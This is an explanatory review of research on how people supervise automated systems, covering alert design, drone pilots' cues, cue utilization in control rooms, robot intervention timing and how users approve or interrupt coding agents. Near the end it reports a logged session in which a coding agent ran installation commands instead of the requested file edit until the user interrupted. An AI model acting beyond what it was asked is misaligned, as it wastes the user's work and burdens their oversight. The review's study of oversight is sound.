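Surprising cases are more likely to be published, so a collection of published cases cannot show how often people prefer a display they use less well. Nielsen and Levy's *Measuring Usability* (1994) examined 113 comparisons from 57 studies of computer interfaces. In about a quarter of the comparisons, users did not prefer the system with which they were more efficient.

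The link is much weaker at the level of individuals. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, reanalysed the raw data of 73 studies. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.196 with measures of efficiency, such as time, and 0.164 with measures of effectiveness, such as errors. To see how little this is, take two users at random and ask how often the more satisfied one is also the more efficient. If both measures follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, the probability is

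$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.196$ this is 56%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Reaching the 75% that Nielsen and Levy found would require a correlation of 0.71.

The two results are compatible because Nielsen and Levy compared group averages. Some people rate everything highly and some are slow with everything, but averaging removes much of this variation. A group's average preference is therefore moderately good evidence of which of two designs works better, but one operator's satisfaction is very weak evidence of how well that operator is doing.

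The way researchers ask about satisfaction also affects how strongly it correlates with other usability measures. Sauro and Lewis (2009) analysed 90 usability tests in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*. Correlations among the measures ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 when users rated each task separately, but from 0.16 to 0.24 when they gave one satisfaction rating for the whole test.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software, where making the wrong choice a quarter of the time wastes a few seconds or causes some irritation. The same error rate would be more serious in an aircraft. Ziv and colleagues cite a study in which novices strongly preferred a "glass cockpit", which has large, colourful digital displays, but flew better with traditional dials. The glass cockpit may have given them more information than they could use.

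### When to ask and when to test

An alert that works well in the laboratory doesn't help users who switch it off. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reported that among Honda cars brought to dealers for servicing, only about a third had lane departure warning switched on, while nearly all had forward collision warning on. Designers who tested only how quickly drivers respond to a lane warning would have missed this, but they might have predicted it by asking drivers whether the warning annoyed them.

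Users also know things about their work that a test can leave out. Smallman and St. John accept that some people ask for realistic displays because they fear a designer will remove information they need. The forecasters who wanted more variables may have had a similar concern. Their request is a reason to run another test, in which they forecast the next day's weather with both kinds of map.

Being allowed to choose may even improve performance. In their own experiment, Ziv and colleagues had 76 students practise golf putting with a visual aid, a large circle beside or around the hole. Students assigned a circle in front of the hole rated it as more helpful, but two days later they putted less consistently than those assigned a circle around it. Of the 19 students who chose the position themselves, 11 also put the circle in front, and they did not show the same loss of consistency. The comparison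 involves few people, and the researchers decided on it only after the experiment, so it is only weak evidence that the same aid can work differently when a person has chosen it.

Designers should choose between alerts and other safety-critical displays by measured performance, provided that the test covers the tasks users have named and includes rare emergencies. If two designs perform equally well in a test hard enough to reveal any difference, designers can give people the one they prefer. It is best to ask people for their preference after they have used both, and to check later whether they have left the display switched on.

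When people dislike the design that works best, a designer can also look for a third option. Smallman and St. John simplified their realistic naval icons into caricatures, which kept a familiar look but dropped the details that made one aircraft hard to tell from another. People performed well with the caricatures and also liked them.

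## How drone pilots and control room operators notice trouble

In the map experiments, everything people needed was on the screen. Supervisors of real machines also depend on cues that nobody designed, and remote operation removes many of them. A pilot in a cockpit can hear the engine lose power and feel the aircraft start to turn, but a drone pilot on the ground gets neither cue unless the control station provides a substitute. *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008), a review for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, found that drone pilots get less sensory information than pilots on board, and fewer kinds of it, so they have more trouble recognising and diagnosing problems. The review recommended alerts that use more than one sense.

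### Engine failures with and without sound

Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, tested whether sound helps people supervise a drone. Thirty-two people each supervised a simulated drone for about 40 minutes. Sixteen held at least a private pilot's certificate and had flown between 73 and 3,000 hours. The other 16 had never flown, and nobody in either group had operated a drone. Half of each group heard engine noise and, when something failed, a continuous beep, while the other half had only the screen. Williams also varied the automation, creating eight groups of four. Half of the participants set each new heading and altitude with on-screen buttons, and for the rest the aircraft followed its route by itself.

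Each person faced four failures of two kinds. In an engine failure, the engine speed fell below 2,000 revolutions per minute and its number on the screen turned red. In a heading failure, the aircraft drifted from its commanded heading, and the heading number turned red once the difference reached 10 degrees. Both failures triggered the same beep, so people had to look at the screen to find out what was wrong. They then pressed a recovery button below the red number.

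Four of the 16 participants without sound failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, while all 16 with sound responded in time. Neither flying experience nor automation made a detectable difference. Williams reports a *p*-value of 0.033 for the effect of sound, but the test used is unreliable with such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives about 0.10. The effect is plausible, since someone looking at the map can easily miss a number changing colour, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

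The people who heard the beep also heard the engine, so the experiment can't show which sound helped, and a designer would need to know that. In a real aircraft, engine noise is an unplanned cue that changes as the engine weakens, so a pilot may react to it before the speed falls below 2,000, the threshold at which the beep starts. Sound did not improve responses to heading failures. Williams points out that engine noise carried no information about those failures, which may explain the result. Another possible reason is that participants who were steering already watched the heading closely.

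Separating the effects of the two sounds would take four groups: no sound, the beep, engine noise, and both. If a sound reduces late responses from 25% to none, a study with about 30 people per group, or 120 in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Participants mostly rated the control station as less complex with sound, but sound improved only their responses to engine failures. A designer who relied on the ratings would have overestimated how much the sound helped.

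### Why an alarm might make a pilot wait

Three of the eight pilots without sound noticed the heading drifting and pressed the recovery button before the number turned red. None of the eight pilots with sound did, nor did any of the non-pilots.

This may be because the alarm replaced the pilots' own monitoring. Pilots who expect a beep have little reason to keep checking the heading, whereas those who have to catch a change of colour must look at it often and are more likely to see it drifting.

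Participants may also have treated the alarm as the standard for when to act. Williams had told them that it would come at 10 degrees. Some of them, pilots and non-pilots alike, noticed the drift early, moved the cursor over the recovery button and waited for the alarm. So although no non-pilot acted early, some had already noticed the fault.

Waiting for the warning was reasonable in this task, because the button worked just as well afterward and an early press might have been a mistake. In a real aircraft, waiting could be harmful. If the heading drifts by one degree per second, a pilot who notices the drift at 4 degrees but waits for an alarm at 10 degrees loses six seconds.

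Chance could also explain the result. If three of the 16 pilots would have reacted early whatever they heard, chance would put all three in the group without sound about one time in ten. The finding is a good reason to run a larger experiment but weak evidence that alarms inhibit experts.

Flying experience had a clearer effect on the steering. The aircraft started about 3 degrees off course and would have missed its next waypoint by 0.8 miles. Every pilot who was steering corrected this, but several non-pilots did not. Williams doubts that only the pilots noticed, and can't say whether their training or their personality made them act. Pilots who were steering also zoomed the map in and out more than other participants. One of them zoomed in so far to stay on the route that an approaching aircraft was off the map, and the pilot never reported it.

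Experience may also affect whether people notice that a cue is missing. Williams cites a review of US military drone accidents in which 26.5% of accidents with the Air Force's Predator drone involved problems with instruments and sensory feedback. These problems were less apparent with other drones. The reviewers speculated that Air Force pilots were more likely to notice the lack of sensory information because they had flown manned aircraft, which the other services did not require. If so, a designer who asks operators what is missing from a control station may learn little from those who have never flown manned aircraft.

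### How EXPERTise scores cue utilization

Flight hours are a rough measure of how well someone handles cues. Researchers led by Mark Wiggins at Macquarie University in Sydney use the EXPERTise test to measure *cue utilization*, a person's skill at recognising and acting on the cues of a task. The test has versions for different occupations. *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* (Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) describes the one for people who control local electricity networks.

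| Task | What the person does | What counts as high cue utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Feature identification | Selects the area of most concern in a diagram of a substation | Answering quickly |
| Feature recognition | Studies a diagram for 20 to 60 seconds, then chooses which of five conditions it showed | More correct answers |
| Feature association | Sees two phrases for two seconds, such as "overhead lines" and "low voltage", and rates how related they are | Ratings that vary widely, given quickly |
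| Feature discrimination | Chooses a response to a problem, such as a hot air balloon caught in overhead wires, then rates how much each feature of the problem mattered | Ratings that vary widely |
| Feature prioritization | Has 90 seconds to open items of information about a problem from a list | Opening fewer items in the order listed |

The scoring assumes that a skilled person distinguishes sharply between cues that matter and cues that don't. Suppose two controllers rate the importance of four features from 1 to 10. One gives 10, 9, 2 and 1, and the other gives 6, 6, 5 and 5. Both sets of ratings average 5.5, but the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 16.25 for the first controller and 0.25 for the second. The first controller therefore gets a much higher score for discrimination.

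To combine the tasks, researchers convert each result to a *z*-score:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the person's result, $\bar{x}$ is the average for everyone tested and $s$ is the standard deviation. If people take 8 seconds on average to find the fault, with a standard deviation of 2, a controller who takes 5 seconds has a *z*-score of −1.5. Because a short time indicates skill, the researchers can reverse the sign to +1.5. A cluster analysis then groups people with similar sets of scores, dividing the sample into a higher and a lower group.

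A weakness of this method is that, in the electricity version, only the recognition task counts correct answers. A controller who gave ratings of 10 and 9 to two irrelevant features would score as well on the discrimination task as one who gave those ratings to the two relevant features. In terms of the lens model, the discrimination score reflects how unequally people weight the cues, so it can be high even if those weights don't match the environment. As outside evidence that the test measures real skill, Wiggins, Auton and colleagues (2024), in *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control*, cite studies in which the groups it identified also differed in how well they diagnosed faults.

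The groups are also relative to the sample, so someone in the higher group of one study might belong in the lower group of another. Sturman and colleagues classed 14 of 38 controllers (37%) as high, while the share was 60% in one experiment with students.

The scores don't simply reflect time in the job. In Sturman and colleagues' sample, the higher-scoring group had worked as controllers for 8.1 years on average and the lower-scoring group for 9.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wiggins and colleagues tested 21 controllers of long-distance transmission networks twice, a year apart. Years of experience explained 2% of the variation in the second score, the first score explained a further 20.9%, and how exciting the controllers found their job explained another 28.3%. These percentages are uncertain because the sample was so small. The controllers also rated their excitement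 in the second year, so those who are good at the job may enjoy it more as a result.

### Slower responses from more skilled people

Speed can be a misleading measure of how well an operator notices trouble. Brouwers, Wiggins and colleagues (2016), in *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance*, gave 58 students a driving version of EXPERTise and then a simulated rail control task that none of them had done before. The students were all drivers aged 18 to 22, which limited differences in driving experience.

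Trains crossed the screen on four tracks for 20 minutes. Even-numbered trains belonged on even lines and odd-numbered trains on odd ones. About half of the 67 trains were heading for the wrong line, and students had seven seconds from a train's appearance to click a switch and divert it. The researchers didn't tell them how much time they had.

The higher group took longer to respond, averaging 2.08 seconds against 1.53 for the lower group. The two groups were equally accurate, and most students made at most one error. Brouwers and colleagues suggest that the higher group realised they had time to spare and used it to work with less effort. But those students might instead have been working harder, by checking each train more carefully.

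A second experiment, with 59 other students, tested these explanations. For the last ten minutes, the students also had to write down each train's number and the time it appeared. The lower group's response times rose, while the higher group's stayed roughly constant. The lower group also reported a larger increase in workload. These results suggest that the higher group had not been working harder all along, because if they had, the extra task should have hurt them more. The lower group had started out faster, but the two groups' average speeds over the whole session were nearly the same, so the lower group probably finished slower.

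This supports the idea that the higher group had found an easier way to do the task, though errors were too rare to show whether it was safer. If the researchers had measured only response times in the first ten minutes, they would have concluded that the lower group was better.

When the trains followed a hidden pattern, people with higher cue utilization were quicker to find it. *The role of cue utilisation in reducing the workload*, by Brouwers, Wiggins and colleagues, describes a similar task in which 61 students saw trains appear in a set sequence, and only trains on two of the four tracks ever needed diverting. *Skill acquisition and cue-based processing*, Brouwers's (2022) doctoral thesis on this series of experiments, reports that the group with higher cue utilization was eleven times more likely to describe the pattern correctly. When given a second task, this group also made fewer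 errors and, this time, responded faster. They knew where the next wrong train would appear, so they could prepare for it.

The advantage of higher cue utilization may depend on how often the operator has to act. In *Cue utilization differentiates resource allocation during sustained attention simulated rail control tasks* (2019), people with lower cue utilization slowed down more over 30 minutes than those with higher cue utilization when trains seldom needed rerouting, but not when trains needed it regularly. Supervising a reliable autonomous system is more like the task with little rerouting.

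### Power controllers during their shifts

Unlike students in a simulator, qualified controllers have habits to draw on. Sturman and colleagues studied 38 of these controllers, all men aged 27 to 60, in four Australian control rooms. Each wore eye-tracking glasses and a small sensor above the right eyebrow for two 20-minute periods of an ordinary working day. The sensor shone near-infrared light into the front of the brain to measure how far the oxygen level there rose above its resting level. Researchers interpret a larger rise as a sign of greater mental effort.

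In the first period, the oxygen level rose by 2.21% in the lower group and 1.10% in the higher group. In the second, it rose by 2.23% and 0.95%, respectively. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in both periods after adjustment for how demanding the controllers found the work (*p* = 0.029 and 0.038). Both results come from the same people, so they support each other less than they seem to.

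The researchers had also expected the higher group to search their screens more efficiently, with fewer and less scattered glances, but they found no difference in eye movements. This may be because little went wrong while they were measuring. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on industrial process control in which successful and unsuccessful participants scanned the screen similarly during normal operation. Once there was a fault, the successful ones concentrated on the relevant readings.

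Sturman and colleagues suggest that employers could use the test to select applicants, or to decide how long each operator should work between breaks. That goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't measure how well the controllers did their job. Lower effort could mean that a controller recognises the state of the network easily and has attention to spare for an emergency, or that the controller is less engaged. To find out, researchers would have to introduce faults in a simulator and count how many each group detected.

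### Learning to fly a drone

Drone operators have fewer cues to work with, so skill in using them might matter more. *Trait-based cue Utilization and initial skill acquisition* (Wiggins, Brouwers and colleagues, 2014) reports that, without formal instruction, people with higher cue utilization landed a simulated light aircraft more accurately after four attempts and needed fewer attempts to learn to take off and land a small drone.

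*Cross-task cue utilization in uncrewed aerial vehicle operations* (2025) tested 60 participants on a realistic surveillance drone simulator. After some training, they did four ten-minute searches for targets, both piloting the drone and operating its sensors. Those who were better at using cues in another context found their first target sooner and worked the sensors more efficiently. They also reported less mental effort in some of the tasks. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for spatial ability, working memory and video game experience, so general ability or practice at similar games probably doesn't explain them.

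The advantage was limited to certain kinds of search. Searching for a target also differs from noticing a fault, because an operator who is searching knows what to look for. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would have been better at noticing the engine failures that Williams simulated, where the sign of trouble was a number that operators had little reason to watch.

### When a familiar pattern changes

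People who learn a pattern quickly can be misled when it changes. In *Operators who readily acquire patterns and cues, risk being miscued*, Brouwers, Wiggins and Griffin (2018) had 75 students take a cue utilization test and then do the rail task for 24 minutes. The trains followed a hidden sequence, which the researchers changed three times without warning. They recorded response times and asked students to describe any pattern they had noticed.

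Brouwers's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that students with higher cue utilization were 2.9 times more likely to identify the pattern. They also slowed down more at the first change, but only among students who had identified the pattern. This suggests that reliance on the pattern caused the slowdown, since a general dislike of change would have affected students whether or not they had identified it.

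The drop in these students' performance was temporary, and later changes did not affect them. They may have learned that the sequence could mislead them and gone back to checking each train's number. The rule about odd and even numbers never changed, so anyone who kept applying it would have been right throughout.

The recovery is less reassuring for a real control room, where the first change may cause an accident. These students had also relied on the pattern for only minutes. A controller who has seen the same sequence for ten years may find it harder to stop relying on it, though the experiment didn't test this.

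Practice with changes might help operators notice trouble. Afzal and colleagues cite a study in which people who had experienced a critical event were better at detecting a later alarm. Training that always presents faults in the same order may make operators worse at this, because they can learn the order and stop looking at the evidence.

### Cues that nuclear operators make for themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which cues people would have, but operators in a working control room can change some of their cues. In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied how operators at two Canadian nuclear plants keep track of the plant when nothing serious is wrong. One plant had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer technology. The researchers watched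 operators at work and interviewed them, partly to find practices that no manual described.

Researchers found that the control room was full of signals even in normal operation, and that the operators' main difficulty was picking out the ones that mattered, rather than staying alert. Afzal and colleagues cite this work as finding that more than half of the alarms were redundant and made it harder for operators to understand the state of the plant. Alarms in such a room are planned cues, but they often give no new information, and operators who respond to every one have less time to look for real trouble. Several alerts can also compete for a crew's attention in a cockpit, as in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

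The operators dealt with this by changing their surroundings. They made important readings easier to notice, reduced meaningless changes and created information that the designers had not provided. For example, operators could move an alarm's threshold so that the alarm sounded when a reading reached a level they were watching for. The alarm served as a reminder, so they could attend to something else in the meantime.

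These adjustments show which cues operators need, and they are better evidence than a survey because operators made them to do their work. But they can be risky, because a colleague on the next shift who doesn't know a threshold was moved may misread the alarm or wait for a warning that will now come later. The observations also come from a small number of plants. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) describes their control rooms as older, so the tricks may not carry over to a room full of computer screens.

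Operators also arrange computer screens to suit themselves. Afzal and colleagues observed the people who manage Australia's main electricity market, who each use seven screens. Operators tended to arrange their applications for convenience in normal operation. When something unexpected happened, they had to look back and forth between distant screens and search by hand through hundreds of text documents for the right procedure. The researchers recommend linking alarms to visual cues and integrating the procedures better into the system.

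### Before removing or automating a cue

Before removing a cue because it seems to be noise or because an automated alarm will replace it, a designer should check whether operators act on it. Asking them helps, but they may not know that they rely on a sound, and those trained without it won't notice that it's missing. A better test is to introduce faults in a simulator, give only some operators the cue, and compare how many faults each group catches and how soon they first act.

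The designer should time these responses from the start of the fault. Timing from the alarm ignores that some pilots would have acted earlier, so it hides the delay when an alarm makes experts wait. The time available also matters. In the rail task, the limit was seven seconds, so a response after two seconds was as good as one after one and a half.

An alarm may also carry less information than the cue it replaces. An operator who sees the heading drift by 3, then 5, then 8 degrees can tell how fast the problem is growing, but one who hears a beep at 10 degrees learns only that the drift has passed a limit. Designers can keep the gradual cue alongside the alarm or replace it with another, such as an on-screen line that lengthens as the aircraft turns away from its commanded heading. Sound alone is not a safe substitute. Afzal and colleagues cite research in which people absorbed in a demanding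 task failed to react to critical alarms.

Automation can also change the order or timing of events without removing anything from the display. Operators who have learned the old sequence need to know about the change beforehand. They should also practise with several sequences in a simulator, so that they don't face an unexpected one for the first time during real operations.

Before replacing a control panel, designers should watch several shifts use the old one and note every threshold operators have moved and every reading they have made easier to see. Operators use these changes as reminders. A new system that fixes all thresholds centrally may be tidier, but it removes those reminders. If designers build them into the new system and show who set each one, the next shift can see them too.

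Removing information can help novices. Brouwers and colleagues cite an experiment in which novice firefighters performed better when they could see only the information that skilled commanders had consulted. A designer copying this approach would need to record which items experts open, including during rare emergencies, and let novices open the rest as they learn.

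## When novices and experts intervene with robots and coding agents

An operator who notices that a machine is having trouble must decide whether to step in or let it recover. Stepping in too early can interrupt a machine that was about to succeed, while waiting too long can leave it stuck or let it do damage. Researchers have compared how novices and experts make this decision with exploring robots and, less directly, with AI programs that write software.

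### Four tunnels, one intervention each

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored unknown tunnels. The participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and at Monash University. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced, based on their self-reported background in AI, robotics and similar simulations. The experienced group had used this simulator for one to five years.

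The screen had four panels. The largest source of information was a three-dimensional map that grew as the robot explored and showed its planned route. The other panels held the robot's camera feeds, status information such as errors and network connection, and a task list with an emergency stop. Participants intervened by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Each person could do this once per tunnel, and doing so ended the simulation. Until then, the robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same run.

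In each tunnel, the robot was delayed in several places before a failure that required intervention. In three tunnels, it got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end, or near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the fourth, it kept moving but took a wrong turn late in the mission. The researchers timed each intervention relative to a baseline, the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for ten seconds.

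Novices intervened earliest, and their timing varied least. The intermediate and experienced groups waited until closer to the failure point. The article shows the average times only in a chart, but its analysis of variance implies that novices intervened roughly 70 seconds before the other two groups, assuming those groups acted at about the same time.

Most people in every group placed the waypoint near the robot. Experienced participants pointed the robot away from the trouble, whereas novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way and, in the first tunnel, sent it into the narrow passage. The researchers then simulated how much ground the robot would cover from each waypoint. It covered the most after help from experienced participants, followed by intermediates. Help from novices produced no detectable gain over the robot working alone.

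Participants' confidence predicted these results poorly. Average confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 was 7.0 for novices, 4.2 for intermediates and 6.8 for experienced participants, although only 19 of the 27 people gave a rating.

### The cues people named

After each tunnel, participants explained why they had intervened. Novices named obvious signs: the robot had stopped, was up against a wall, or was going back over ground it had covered. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds whenever the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant said the robot's navigation had become inefficient, and admitted that in another tunnel it might have corrected itself with more time. Both comments the article quotes from the experienced group are from this participant.

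People gave these reasons afterwards, but the reasons fit the timing of their interventions. A robot that pauses at a junction looks much like one that is permanently stuck. Someone who has watched it recover many times knows that a short pause means little, but a novice can't tell this from the screen. A designer could supply some of that knowledge by showing how long the robot has been still and how often it has recovered from pauses of that length.

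In the third tunnel, the robot met no serious difficulty until near the end, when it drove into a long passage it had already explored instead of a shorter one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and overall the robot covered more ground when left alone than when people helped. The wrong turn was hard to see because the robot kept moving instead of pausing. To catch it, an operator had to compare the planned route with the gaps in the map.

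This tunnel also shows a flaw in the timing measure, which would count an operator as early whether they foresaw a failure and steered the robot around it or were alarmed by a harmless pause. Intervening close to the failure point is therefore not a sign of skill in itself, and the distance the robot covers afterwards is a better test.

Of the 27 participants, 25 said they would help if the robot asked, and two had no preference. Most also preferred being asked to deciding for themselves when to step in. The article doesn't report how many, but its test statistic fits only if 16 or 17 people chose the most popular answer. Jiang and colleagues report that the preference was stronger among novices and suggest that robots should prompt them more than experts, perhaps by estimating expertise from behaviour. However, expertise had no significant effect on the answers. No robot in the experiment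 asked for help, so it is unknown whether requests would have improved anyone's timing.

### Why 108 trials are not 108 people

The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than it looks, because the article's test of expertise treats each person's four trials as if they came from different people. Twenty-seven people in three groups each supervised four tunnels, which makes 108 trials. Since a person's expertise is the same in all four trials, the test should have 24 error degrees of freedom (the amount of independent information for estimating random variation), which is 27 people minus three groups. The article uses 96, which is 108 trials minus the 12 combinations of group and tunnel. That would be right if 108 different people had each supervised one tunnel.

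This matters because a patient person will tend to wait in all four tunnels. Four late interventions by one patient expert are then closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's times in any two tunnels, after allowing for group and tunnel, the corrected test statistic is

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{F_{\text{reported}}}{1 + 3\rho}$$

The reported test statistic for timing is 5.35, with a *p*-value of 0.006. With 24 degrees of freedom, the statistic has to exceed 3.40 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Adjusting for the correlation between one person's trials, $\rho$, brings it below 3.40 if $\rho$ is more than about 0.19. At a correlation of 0.3, which would not be unusual for one person doing the same task four times, the *p*-value is about 0.08. The result for where people placed their waypoints is more fragile, because its reported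 statistic of 3.40 would be borderline even if each person's trials were unrelated. The researchers could check both results with their existing data by averaging each person's four trials and comparing the 27 averages.

The small expert group is a separate problem that reanalysis can't fix. With five people, one unusually patient expert shifts the group's average by a fifth of that person's difference from the others. The five also knew this simulator, so their patience may reflect familiarity with one robot rather than general skill at supervising robots. A cue utilization test might have distinguished familiarity from skill better than a background questionnaire. Participants' average age was 28.8 years (SD 4.9), so the experiment provides no evidence about older operators.

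### A health bar for a robot

If novices can't tell a harmless pause from a failure, a designer might give them a single measure of how well the robot is performing. Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, borrowed the health bar from video games. Their bar combined signs of degraded performance, such as the effects of rough ground or sensor noise, into a number from 0 to 1. It was green above 0.7, amber from 0.5 to 0.7 and red below that, with gradual changes between colours.

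Eight people guided a simulated robot through two search-and-rescue courses, one with the bar and one without. They could let the robot drive itself between waypoints or take over with a joystick. Meanwhile, to keep them busy, they had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional objects were the same.

| Average | With the bar | Without the bar | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the run in which the robot's health was below 0.7 | 62% | 78% | 0.17 |
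| Share of that time under manual control | 65% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Correct answers on the second task | 90% | 95% | 0.02 |

With the bar, people took over more when the robot was in difficulty but did slightly worse on the other task, perhaps because they had one more thing to look at. Each condition also used a different course, so differences between the courses could account for some of these results.

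Novices said they responded to the bar's colours more than experienced operators did, while experienced operators wanted more information about the robot's condition. Ramesh and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this second difference was statistically significant, and eight participants are too few to be confident in it. They also did not report how much each group's behaviour changed when the bar changed colour. They could have measured that by showing a red bar while the robot was driving well and counting who took over. Three participants complained that the colour sometimes failed to match the robot's state. One found amber confusing because, unlike red and green, it did not suggest what to do.

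Giving experienced operators everything they ask for can also overload them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students familiar with drones recordings of missions in which several drones displayed explanations of what they were doing. When events coincided, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then changed the display to give a full explanation only when a drone's confidence in its own decision was low.

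### An amber border for stationary cars

A cue led people to take over more in the health bar experiment, but cues can also lead people to hold back. This happened in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a Coventry University study of people remotely monitoring automated cars. Twenty-four people each watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars on one large screen, for 15 minutes per fleet. They had to spot stuck cars and hand them to another operator, and ignore cars that had stopped for an ordinary reason.

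Each car had a video feed, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a text message explaining why it had stopped. A coloured border around the video showed the car's risk assessment. Green meant the car was moving. After ten seconds at a standstill, the border usually turned amber, which meant the car had stopped, probably temporarily. Red meant the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

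Near the end of each trial, one car stopped for much longer than ten seconds and its border did not turn amber. People intervened more often without the amber alert, both when the car needed help (*p* = 0.004) and when it didn't (*p* = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more cars that needed help. The alert therefore made people less willing to intervene, but no better at telling whether a car needed help.

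Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to do something about a stationary car, and that the alert relieved it by showing that the system had registered the stop. A simpler explanation is that amber meant a temporary stop, so waiting was the proper response. A border that stayed green on a stationary car contradicted the video and the timer, so an operator could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the car.

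The timer was always on, so the experiment can't show what it contributed. Participants said they valued it, but they were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (correlation 0.83), and a running clock may have made them more impatient. More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved cars picking up or dropping off passengers, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants couldn't see how boarding was going, and some asked for a camera inside the car or further messages.

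The text message was the strongest cue. When it was a request for help, people intervened 92% of the time, and when it wasn't, they held back 94% of the time. Relying on the message works well only if the car can detect when it needs help. A robot that has taken a wrong turn without detecting the error, as in the third tunnel, would not send a request. Bogg and Birrell did not compare experts with novices, so we don't know whether experienced monitors would have questioned the messages more.

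### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Records from coding agents cover far more people than any of these experiments. A *coding agent* is an AI program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and then reads files, writes code and runs commands by itself. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is one of the most widely used. Under its default settings in early 2026, it stopped before each action and showed a permission prompt asking the user to approve or reject the action. Users could also turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they saw something wrong.

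In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

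Part of the rise in interruptions could come from users switching to automatic approval. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, whereas a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. If the interruption rate depended only on approval mode and not on experience, people on automatic approval would have to interrupt in about 21% of turns, and everyone else in about 1%, to produce the published figures. That gap is very large, so the switch alone probably doesn't explain the rise, but separate interruption rates for each mode would show whether it does.

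Other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike the agent's work may also quit long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have trusted it more from the start.

The number of sessions measures experience rather than expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure expertise directly, using about 400,000 sessions in which an AI model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Firm evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 15% of novice sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned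 5% to 7%.

This suggests that experts are better at getting an agent out of difficulty, but the comparison is partly circular. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Catching a mistake therefore raises both the user's expertise rating and the session's chance of success.

### Independent studies of developers

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found that developers' experience on a project was related to how carefully they checked a coding agent's work. The study examined 9,427 pull requests produced with four coding agents up to August 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project, which someone must accept before it takes effect. The study compared 390 core developers, who had written or reviewed the largest shares of their project's earlier changes, with 1,311 peripheral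 developers. Peripheral developers were more likely to accept an agent's change without running any automated checks, while core developers more consistently waited for the checks to pass.

However, a core developer is someone who has done much of a project's work, which is easier on a small project. The two groups may therefore have worked on different kinds of software, and some projects may not have had automated checks to run.

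In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game in an experiment. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Among students with the agent, those who had scored poorly on an initial programming quiz produced code as accurate as high scorers' code but understood it less. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically also tended to understand their code less, though they may have accepted the edits because they understood less to begin with.

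The quality of the finished code is therefore a poor measure of how well someone supervised the agent. A student who understood nothing could hand in work as good as that of one who checked every line, unless the agent made a mistake.

Experienced developers do not watch coding agents all the time either. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers with at least three years' experience working on their own projects. While the agent ran, they read its reasoning, followed its commands and file changes, and looked at partial results. At other times they deliberately waited, and planned other work or, in one case, watched YouTube. One developer described reading for a while, doing something else, then returning and stopping the agent if something seemed "really off". The study included no novices, so it can't show whether novices look at different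 things.

### What the logs leave out

A log records when a user interrupts an agent, but not which cue prompted the interruption. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real exchanges with coding agents, a user asked for a change to a project's introductory text file. When the agent began running installation commands instead, the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The user may have read the first command, noticed that the file wasn't changing, or felt that the job was taking too long. Each possibility would call for a different display.

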